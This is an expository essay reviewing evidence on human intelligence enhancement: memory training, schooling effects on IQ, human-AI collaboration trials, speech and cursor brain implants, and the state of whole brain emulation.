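Working memory holds the information a person is using, such as the digits to carry in a long sum. People with more of it tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so psychologists hoped that training working memory would raise fluid intelligence. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it did, after a few weeks of practice at a task called n-back. The trainee follows a stream of items and says whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier.

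Later evidence mostly went against them. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 training studies. People gained about 0.8 standard deviations, equivalent to 12 IQ points, on tasks identical or very similar to the trained ones, and about 0.3 on other tests of working memory. On verbal ability, nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic, they gained less than 0.1 on average, or under 1.5 points. Psychologists call this a failure of far transfer, because the gains barely extended to tasks unlike the trained ones.

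The comparison group matters a great deal in these trials. People tend to score higher the second time they take a test, and volunteers who have trained for weeks may also try harder because they expect to improve. A group that does nothing controls for retaking the test but not for expecting to improve. A better trial gives the comparison group some other demanding exercise, which researchers call an active control. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* notes that meta-analyses which separate the two kinds of control typically find no far transfer.

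*Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a randomised trial in adults aged 18 to 40, compared six weeks of online memory training with six weeks of mental speed training and with no training. Both trained groups improved at their own exercises. Scores on several intelligence tests also rose, but about equally in all three groups. Without the untrained group, that rise might have been mistaken for an effect of the training.

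A gain in working memory itself would still be useful, and *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which combined six earlier meta-analyses in 2024, found a small one. But the typical course in these studies takes only about ten hours, so the trials don't rule out larger gains from years of practice. School is a closer test of that because it lasts for years.

Electrical stimulation has an even weaker record in healthy young adults. In the most common method, transcranial direct current stimulation, an experimenter passes one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, hoping to make the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled the effects of single sessions on healthy people and found no reliable benefit for any mental ability they examined. Other reviewers have found small gains when people train their working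 memory during stimulation, but the studies they reviewed are small and vary widely in electrode position and current.

The best result comes from older people. Grover and colleagues (2022) applied a weak alternating current, tuned to particular brain rhythms, to volunteers aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on each of four days. Their memory for lists of words improved, and the gain lasted at least a month. If other laboratories can repeat this result, the stimulation may help people whose memory has declined with age. The trial gives little evidence about whether a current could improve a healthy memory at its peak.

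### A year of school

The largest well-supported gains in test scores come from school. Researchers cannot randomly keep children out of school, and simply comparing people with more and less schooling would mislead, because more intelligent pupils tend to stay longer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore pooled studies that account for this in different ways, covering more than 600,000 people.

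| Comparison | How it works | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| School-entry date | Children born just before the cut-off start a year earlier than children born just after it | 5.2 IQ points |
| Change in the leaving age | A new law makes some pupils stay longer than slightly older pupils did | 2.1 IQ points |
| Earlier test score | Two people had the same score when young, but one got more education | 1.2 IQ points |

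The first two comparisons are natural experiments, in which a rule separates otherwise similar people. In Norway, for instance, the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas changing at different times. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, a study of more than 100,000 young men who took the army's intelligence test at 19 found a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year of schooling.

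The smallest figure in the table is also the least certain. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether higher education produces any gain at all once measurement error is taken into account. Suppose two 18-year-olds both score 110, but one was unlucky on the day and would normally get 113, while the other was lucky and would normally get 107. The first is more likely to go to university. If only the first goes, and they score 113 and 107 at age 30, a researcher who matched them on their earlier scores would wrongly credit university with a 6-point gain.

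*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used a different method and arrived at a figure between the extremes. It used genetic variants associated with longer schooling, which people inherit more or less at random, to estimate that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points. The estimate is valid only if the variants affect intelligence through schooling and not directly, which is hard to guarantee.

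Twelve years of school almost certainly add less than the 60 or so points implied by multiplying 5.2 points by twelve. The school-entry studies test children soon after the extra year, before the advantage has had much time to fade, and later years appear to add less. Test makers also set the average of 100 using people who have been to school, so an adult in a rich country with an IQ of 100 has already had most of this enhancement.

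Schooling may also improve particular skills without improving general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* studied about 1,100 Scots who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at 70. A model in which education raised performance on specific tests fitted their scores better than one in which it raised the general factor *g*. This looks like a milder version of the memory-training result, though the skills that schools teach are much more useful than skill at n-back.

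Extra schooling doesn't seem to favour children who already have an advantage. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) compared 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 on either side of a school entry date and found no sign that the benefit depended on a child's genetic score for mental ability. More school could therefore raise the average without changing the gap between the top and the middle.

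### Chess players with computers

Drugs, training and school all aim to improve what a person can do unaided. Engelbart's standard was what a person can do with tools, and chess provided an early test of it, much as Vinge had suggested. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

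In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they were exceptionally good at deciding which program to consult and which positions to examine more deeply. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and could also beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

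Chess programs then kept improving, and that advantage shrank. Correspondence players can consult programs and take days over a move, yet nearly every game in their recent world championships has ended in a draw. Chess played without mistakes is probably a draw, so these results don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. But a player who overrules a modern program usually chooses a worse move.

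### When a person and an AI beat either one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments that had measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. It used them to answer two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a person does better with AI than without it, and whether the pair does better than either would alone.

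People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations on average, so the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted ones. But the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the pair outperformed the human alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for different tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%.

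A likely reason is that someone who knows birds can tell when the AI has made a mistake, while someone who can barely spot a fake review doesn't know when to overrule it. If so, the person's contribution depends on judging the AI's answers, which gets harder as the AI becomes better at the task than the person.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results involved creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Most experiments used a crude form of teamwork in which the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision. Only three assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance.

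Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) thought the experiments had also given people too little chance to learn. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant did 30 trials in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with such feedback.

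In studies where the AI explained its suggestions and people were told the correct answers, human-AI pairs outperformed the better partner working alone by an estimated 0.30, though the true figure could be zero or below. When the AI explained its suggestions but people got no such feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.31. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

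Feedback could help in two ways, with different implications for enhancement. People may learn to catch the AI's mistakes, which makes the pair better than the AI alone, or they may learn that the AI is usually right and stop interfering, in which case the pair can at best equal it. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow individual trials, people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had useful information about its reliability, which looks more like the second way.

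The experiments in both analyses date from before July 2023, and AI has improved a lot since. Goh and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger AI, GPT-4. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Those who could had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to it barely improved the doctors' scores, perhaps because many used it like a search engine or trusted their first diagnosis. The trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors, because the cases were neat written summaries rather than real patients.

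### Programmers who thought they were faster

Software is the best place to look for large gains from AI, because AI systems are so good at programming. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task. Those with AI features spent about 21% less time on it, with a wide margin of error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a more realistic setting. Sixteen programmers worked on real tasks in large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks in advance, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the programmers believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

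Screen recordings showed that the programmers wrote less code and searched less, but spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew things about their projects that the AI didn't, because nobody had written them down. The slowdown is compatible with the finding that pairs do well when the human is the better partner, because Vaccaro and colleagues mostly measured the quality of results, and consulting a weaker adviser can improve the work while slowing it down.

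The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a larger one with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable.

The trouble was that programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back jobs they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours either way, plus one of the kind he withholds. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but a trial of the nine he submits would show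 no saving. The 47% may overstate the value of AI, since without it he might never have done the tenth job. METR thinks its figures are probably lower bounds, and that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) instead asked people how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For March 2025, around when the first trial measured a slowdown, the median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3 times. The survey covered different people, and this estimate was of value rather than time, so both results could be correct. But METR's staff, who knew that participants' beliefs had differed from the measured results in the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

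### What people can do after the AI is gone

If AI teaches people something, the benefit should last when they work without it. Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%.

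Then the pupils took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never used one. Many had asked it for the answers. The tutoring version avoided most of this harm, but its users did no better than the pupils who had worked from books, even though they had done far better during practice.

Adults can also learn less when AI helps them with a new skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete a task using a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. People who asked it to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code.

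These trials concern skills that people were still learning, whereas Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%. The study compared two periods and assigned nobody at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

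AI can still be a useful tool even if it weakens some skills. Pocket calculators probably weakened mental arithmetic, and few people would give them up. But heavy use of AI can leave people less able to work unaided, which by that measure is the opposite of enhancement. People whose judgement has weakened are also less able to catch the AI's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is what made the best human-AI pairs work.

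### Adding the gains together

None of these trials combined a drug, memory training and extra schooling. Adding methylphenidate's average of 3.2 points, 1.5 for the broader effects of memory training and 5.2 for a year of school gives a generous estimate of about 10 points. This treats every test as an IQ test and assumes that the benefits don't overlap. A gain of that size would bring an average person to 110, a score that a quarter of people already exceed. The drug's effect would wear off the same day, and adults can't go back and start school a year earlier.

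If a treatment gave everyone the same gain, though, even 3 IQ points would take the most intelligent person alive slightly beyond the current human limit. It would also nearly double the number of people with an IQ above 145, from about 1.3 to 2.6 per thousand, because so few people are that far above the average. That could be valuable for science.

However, the evidence that everyone gains equally is poor. In the knapsack trial, the better performers did worse on the drugs. Kasparov lost his advantage when both players had computers. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, GPT-4 improved the work of below-average performers by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. In each case the weaker people gained more, which narrowed the gap but did not improve the best performers much.

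Tools can take people past the human range by Engelbart's standard. A beginner who copies moves from a chess program on a phone can beat the world champion. But the program would have won without the beginner, so this counts as enhancement only if the person doesn't need to add anything. People still contribute only if they know something the AI doesn't or can recognise its mistakes.

People often add something to an AI's work on long projects today, because somebody has to choose the goal, supply background that nobody wrote down and notice when the work has gone wrong. Few of the experiments tested this kind of work, so their average loss of 0.23 may be too pessimistic for it. The experiments also suggest how people could stop adding anything. Once an AI is better at the whole job and a person can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones, the person does best by accepting whatever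 it produces, which makes the pair exactly as capable as the AI alone.

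## Brain implants and brain emulation

Implants and brain emulation are at a much earlier stage than drugs and training, which researchers can test on dozens or thousands of volunteers. Only a few people, most of them paralysed, have used an implant to speak or move a cursor, and emulation has produced only partial models of small animals. These demonstrations can show that something is possible, but not how reliably it works or what it would do for a healthy person.

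### From an electrode to a word

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a fine electrode in the brain picks up the spikes of the few neurons nearest its tip. The motor cortex is the strip of brain that controls the muscles. When a person tries to speak, its neurons fire in patterns that depend on the intended sounds. They still do this in many people whose muscles no longer respond. A speech implant records these patterns, and a program called a decoder converts them into words.

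Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the best-documented system. Its user is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The system then works in four steps:

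1. A computer registers a spike whenever the voltage at an electrode dips past a set threshold. It also measures the power of the fast part of the signal, so 256 electrodes give 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the latest numbers into a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English, plus silence.
3. Language models find the sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, that best fits those sounds and makes sense as English.
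4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own voice before his illness can read them out.

The network learns from sentences the man tries to read aloud from a screen, and from his own sentences once he confirms that the system decoded them correctly. It keeps adjusting during use because the signals drift from day to day. A cursor decoder works in much the same way, but it converts attempted hand movements into the speed and direction of a pointer.

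The system relies heavily on language models, which can use context to identify the word the man meant when the sounds are unclear. It decodes his attempts to speak, not his thoughts in general. He still makes the facial movements of speech, usually without sound, and the words can't come faster than he can try to say them.

### Words per minute and bits per second

In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported the first decoding of speech from a large vocabulary, at 62 words per minute, though nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. The same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute using electrodes on the brain's surface, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. Card and colleagues then cut the error rate to below 1%, but at a slower speed.

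Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk co-founded, announced a faster result in October 2026. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that a participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use. The announcement wasn't peer-reviewed and concerned one person. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 was the average or the peak, or whether the test sentences were chosen in advance.

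People with brain implants can also type by trying to move their fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a man who typed this way at 22 words per minute, and Neuralink claims its own participants reach up to 40.

| Method | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
| Speech, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | about 25% |
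| Speech with sound, Card and colleagues | 31 | under 1% |
| Silent speech, Card and colleagues | 50 | 3.5% |
| Speech, Neuralink (2026, unpublished) | 75 | 5.8% |
| Attempted finger movements | 22 | 1.6% |
| *Healthy person typing on a phone* | *36* | |
| *Healthy person in conversation* | *160* | |

Performance in daily life is harder to measure, because nobody else knows what the person meant to say. The man in the study by Card and colleagues used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and rated each sentence himself. Of 183,060 sentences, the system got 53% exactly right. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% mostly correct. The remaining 8% were wrong. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about seven when an expert interpreter relayed his speech, and he kept a full-time job.

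Researchers measure cursor control by asking the user to select squares in a grid. The usual formula is

$$B = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\times(\text{right selections} - \text{wrong selections})}{\text{time in seconds}}$$

where $N$ is the number of squares and $B$ is the rate in bits per second. Wrong selections count against the user because, on a real keyboard, each one would need a deletion. A grid of 14 by 14 has 196 squares, so each right selection is worth 7.6 bits. Card and colleagues measured 2.90 bits per second on a grid of that size, or one square about every 2.6 seconds.

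In 2017, the best of three volunteers at Stanford reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of the company's own announcements, reports that several Neuralink participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, which it gives as the average for a healthy person with a mouse, and that one passed 10 in his first week. Teams use different grids, so comparisons between them are rough. Neuralink had given implants to 21 people by January 2026.

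An eye-tracking camera needs no surgery and sometimes works better than a brain implant. On a grid with large squares, the man in the study by Card and colleagues scored 2.59 bits per second with his gaze and 1.67 with his implant. On a grid with small squares, he scored 0.80 with his gaze and 2.90 with the implant.

The long-term reliability of brain implants is still uncertain. In Neuralink's first patient, the electrode threads partly pulled out of the brain, and Musk estimated that 10% to 15% still worked. Neuralink changed its procedure and says the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 people. In the study by Card and colleagues, which used an older type of electrode, over 90% of the electrodes still detected spikes after 19 months, but the wires pass through the skin and a carer spends about 20 minutes connecting them each day.

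These gains are very large for someone who can't speak or move, but they don't improve on normal abilities. A healthy person would need brain surgery to get even the best of these implants, and could then use it to converse at half the usual speed and point about as well as with a mouse. Nothing in the results suggests that the users think better than they did before they became ill.

### Stimulating memory

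Implants can also send signals into the brain, which comes closer to changing thought. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues tried this with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already placed electrodes in the hippocampus to find the source of their seizures. The hippocampus is essential for forming memories. The researchers recorded activity there while the patients memorised images, then built a model that used firing in one part of the hippocampus to predict the firing in the next part when a memory formed. They delivered the predicted pattern as electrical pulses while the patients looked at new images.

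Memory for the images improved by 37% over a short delay and by 35% over a longer one. These percentages are relative to each patient's usual performance, so someone who would normally recognise 40 images might recognise 54.

The follow-up was less impressive. Roeder and colleagues (2024) tested fixed stimulation patterns in 14 patients, each meant to help them remember a whole category of images, such as animals or buildings. Stimulation significantly changed memory in 22% of the combinations of patient and category, but more than a third of those changes were declines. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, less than a fifth were declines.

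Other studies show that the effect of stimulation depends heavily on where and when it is delivered. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without such a model, and the patients' memory got worse. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated a different area only when brain activity suggested that a patient would fail to memorise a word, and recall rose by about 15%.

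All of these patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and doctors had implanted the electrodes for medical reasons. It would be hard to justify opening the skulls of healthy volunteers for the same experiment. The results are promising for people with memory loss, but there is no direct evidence that stimulation can improve a good memory beyond its normal range.

### The case for merging with AI

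Musk's larger aim for Neuralink has always been a link fast enough to let people and AI work as one. He argues that people risk falling far behind AI, and that their main handicap is how slowly they get information out of their heads, often by typing with two thumbs on a phone. In a post of October 2026, reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), he promised that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

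Sam Altman made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He thought people and AI would come into conflict if they were like two species that both wanted to dominate, so it would be better for them to form one team. He also thought the merge had begun, because phones already shape what people do and think. In January 2026, his start-up Merge Labs announced about $250 million in funding, with OpenAI among the investors. Merge Labs plans to connect to neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in the brain tissue. This would avoid much of the damage that implants cause. At its launch, the company had not demonstrated such a device in a person.

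According to Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a participant in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to give orders to an AI agent, Musk's Grok, which carried out tasks on a computer. This was a prototype with one user, and Neuralink has published no figures on its speed or accuracy.

The demonstration connects a brain to an AI in the same sense that a keyboard does. The man composes an instruction, the implant turns it into text, and Grok receives it. Sending instructions faster doesn't help him tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, which is the skill that seemed to matter most in the experiments on human–AI teams.

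### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, suggests that the brain is the slow part, contrary to Musk's assumption that it is the connection. A fast typist manages 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Readers can often guess the next letter of English text, so each character carries only about one bit of new information, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, memory contests, blindfolded Rubik's cube solving and professional video gaming.

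On this scale, speech at 160 words per minute carries about 13 bits per second, and Neuralink's 75 words per minute carries about 6. The grid tests use a different formula, so their figures are roughly comparable. Zheng and Meister predicted that even with an implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and said he could just use a telephone.

Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and that a large part of the cortex is specialised in interpreting this data. A screen is therefore already a very good way to get information into the brain, and an implant that bypassed the eyes would have to work without the visual system's processing.

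One reply is that 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does. The implant company Paradromics estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second. Walking over rough ground involves constant small corrections that people make without noticing, and a system that controlled a robotic body would need to capture them. That is a good reason to build faster implants for paralysed people, but it has less bearing on whether they could reason or decide faster.

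Another reply cites the speed of the hardware. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's device. But the company got that figure by playing sounds to sheep and decoding which ones they had heard. The test measured how fast the electrodes could collect information the experimenters supplied, not how fast an animal or a person could generate it. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first human participant had used the device to speak, so a comparable figure for people may follow.

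The most interesting objection is that Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, and people may think far more than they manage to express. An architect can picture a building in a moment and need an hour to describe it. An implant that could read the picture directly would bypass words. This is possible, but mental images are often much vaguer than they feel, and no implant has done anything like it. Today's speech decoders can't provide the breakthrough Musk promises, because they depend on the person trying to say each word. At ten times the speed of conversation, that person would have to think of 1,600 words per minute.

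*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* accepts most of this criticism and proposes connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. Nobody knows how to write a program whose output would be useful to neurons, but neurons can already work with one another. Electrodes could link distant areas of one brain, or two people's brains, leaving the neurons to learn how to use the connections. The essay gives a rough guess that a major difference would require more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. It also notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Unless that problem is solved before the number of electrodes increases a hundredfold, the damage could outweigh the benefit.

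### Adding brain tissue

Another way around the brain's limits is to enlarge it. Researchers can grow small clusters of brain tissue, called brain organoids, from stem cells. They have put human organoids into rodents' brains, where some formed working connections. In 2022, researchers in Melbourne connected a flat layer of about 800,000 lab-grown neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong, and the cells became somewhat better at returning the ball.

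*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares organoids with implants in a formal model. With an implant, a machine can do any amount of processing, but the brain still has to handle whatever passes between them. If a decision counts as the person's own only when the brain makes the crucial steps, the brain's capacity limits how much the person can decide. Organoids would raise that limit because they add to the brain itself, but with a growing risk that the person's identity changes. Kitamura therefore favours a mixture of the two.

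The model helps explain why connecting a brain to a faster computer might not make anyone wiser. But it contains no experiments, and it assumes that an organoid can grow without limit and that its neurons will contribute to thought, neither of which anyone knows how to achieve. The *Overview* essay suggests transplanting at least 100 million neurons, about 0.1% of the number in a human brain. It warns that laboratories can't yet grow high-quality neurons, and that long-distance connections may limit thinking more than the number of cells does.

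### What copying a brain involves

Whole brain emulation avoids the limits of living tissue by moving the entire mind to a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the standard plan in their 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, examines how far each part of that plan has come.

- **Scanning.** Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope.
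- **Tracing.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a complete wiring diagram, or connectome.
- **Modelling.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron and synapse behaves. The diagram doesn't contain this information, so it has to come from recordings of living brains.
- **Running.** A computer runs the model, with a real or simulated body that provides sensations and carries out movements. Researchers compare its activity and behaviour with the original's.

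Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them by the same internal causes as the brain. For example, a language model trained on a person's diary until it wrote just like them would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would have the memory or know that it didn't. The distinction matters for AGI because many useful machines, including every current language model, imitate human output without copying any brain.

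### The worm and the fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, researchers published its wiring diagram, which they had pieced together by hand from several worms. Nobody has fully emulated the worm since, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough. Volunteers started a project called OpenWorm in 2011, and their virtual worm can crawl but can't yet learn or follow a scent as a real one does. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the zigzag path of a worm approaching food.

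Part of the difficulty was a lack of good recordings of the worm's neurons at work. Even now, the best datasets cover only about half of them at once. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, a purely statistical approach, could predict about the next 20 seconds of activity fairly well. But those networks are simulations rather than emulations, because they learn the patterns of activity without reproducing the cells that cause them.

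In October 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. AI did most of the tracing, but people spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting it.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that diagram into a working model by treating every neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and help start feeding. It also predicted parts of the circuit for grooming the antennae. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's motion vision from its wiring and trained it to detect movement. The activity of the model's neurons matched measurements from 26 earlier studies that it had not been trained on.

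In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed under the control of the Shiu model, and some people called it the first brain upload. The wiring did come from a real fly, which makes this a real advance on animation. But the model's neurons are greatly simplified and don't learn, and engineers had to decide how a few of its outputs would drive the virtual body. It can't have the habits or memories of the fly that supplied the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues had rated existing models on ten aspects of realism a few months earlier and found that none scored highly on all of them. (Shiu is a co-author of that report, so it isn't hostile to the approach.)

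### From a fly to a person

After the larval zebrafish, whose whole brain several teams have already scanned, the next animal up in size that researchers are seriously trying to map is the mouse. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the animal's brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos, then scanned the same tissue. Very few datasets link activity and wiring in a single animal.

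The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains some 16,000 cells identified as neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

| Brain | Neurons | Increase | Cost of mapping at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 times | $8.6 trillion |

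A human brain therefore has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The cost column uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for recent work on larval zebrafish, which is down from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm. The zebrafish figure is probably too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and harder to trace. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to just over a cent per neuron, another 8,600-fold improvement. That isn't absurd, because AI is quickly reducing the amount of checking needed, but it is a much larger reduction than the field has achieved since 1986.

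The images also take up an extraordinary amount of space. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ points, and at two bytes per point the whole brain needs

$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 2 = 2.4\times10^{21} \text{ bytes,}$$

or 2.4 zettabytes. The best compression methods reduce such data by up to 128 times, which would leave about 19 million terabytes.

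Running a model of a human brain may be easier than obtaining one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A brain's 86 billion neurons would therefore need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips. AI companies already operate bigger clusters, though their chips might not exchange signals fast enough to run the model in real time. Researchers have simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has. But because nobody has a human wiring diagram, they had to infer or invent most of the connections, so the simulations tested the computers rather than reproduced a human brain.

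### What the wiring diagram leaves out

An electron microscope shows where synapses are, but reveals little about which receptors they contain or how strongly they act. It also misses much of the chemistry that changes how a neuron responds. Brains use many signalling molecules that drift beyond the synapse and affect other cells, sometimes for hours. The worm C. elegans has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one type of these molecules.

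In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *C. elegans* predicts the way signals travel between its neurons. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as the connectome predicted, partly because some neurons influenced one another without a synapse between them. This is probably the strongest evidence that a connectome alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. Models of the fly brain show that it can still be enough to reproduce some behaviours, especially quick responses such as feeding and grooming.

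Human thought also depends on slower changes, such as the changes in synapses that let people learn. An emulation without them couldn't learn anything after its scan. The *Overview* essay argues that scientists understand what happens in a neuron within a second far better than processes that take longer than about five seconds, and that thinking requires both. An emulation that got the fast processes right and the slow ones wrong might recognise a face but be unable to hold a conversation.

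Better recordings would help researchers fill in these gaps, but there is a physical limit to what they can record in a living mammal. They can keep a dead brain under the microscope for years, but a living animal has to survive the experiment. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with enough precision to identify each one. In the mouse, the record is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain, and the measurements are too slow to catch many individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to measure everything in worms, flies and young fish, learn how structure determines function, and use what they learn to predict how neurons behave in a scanned mammalian brain.

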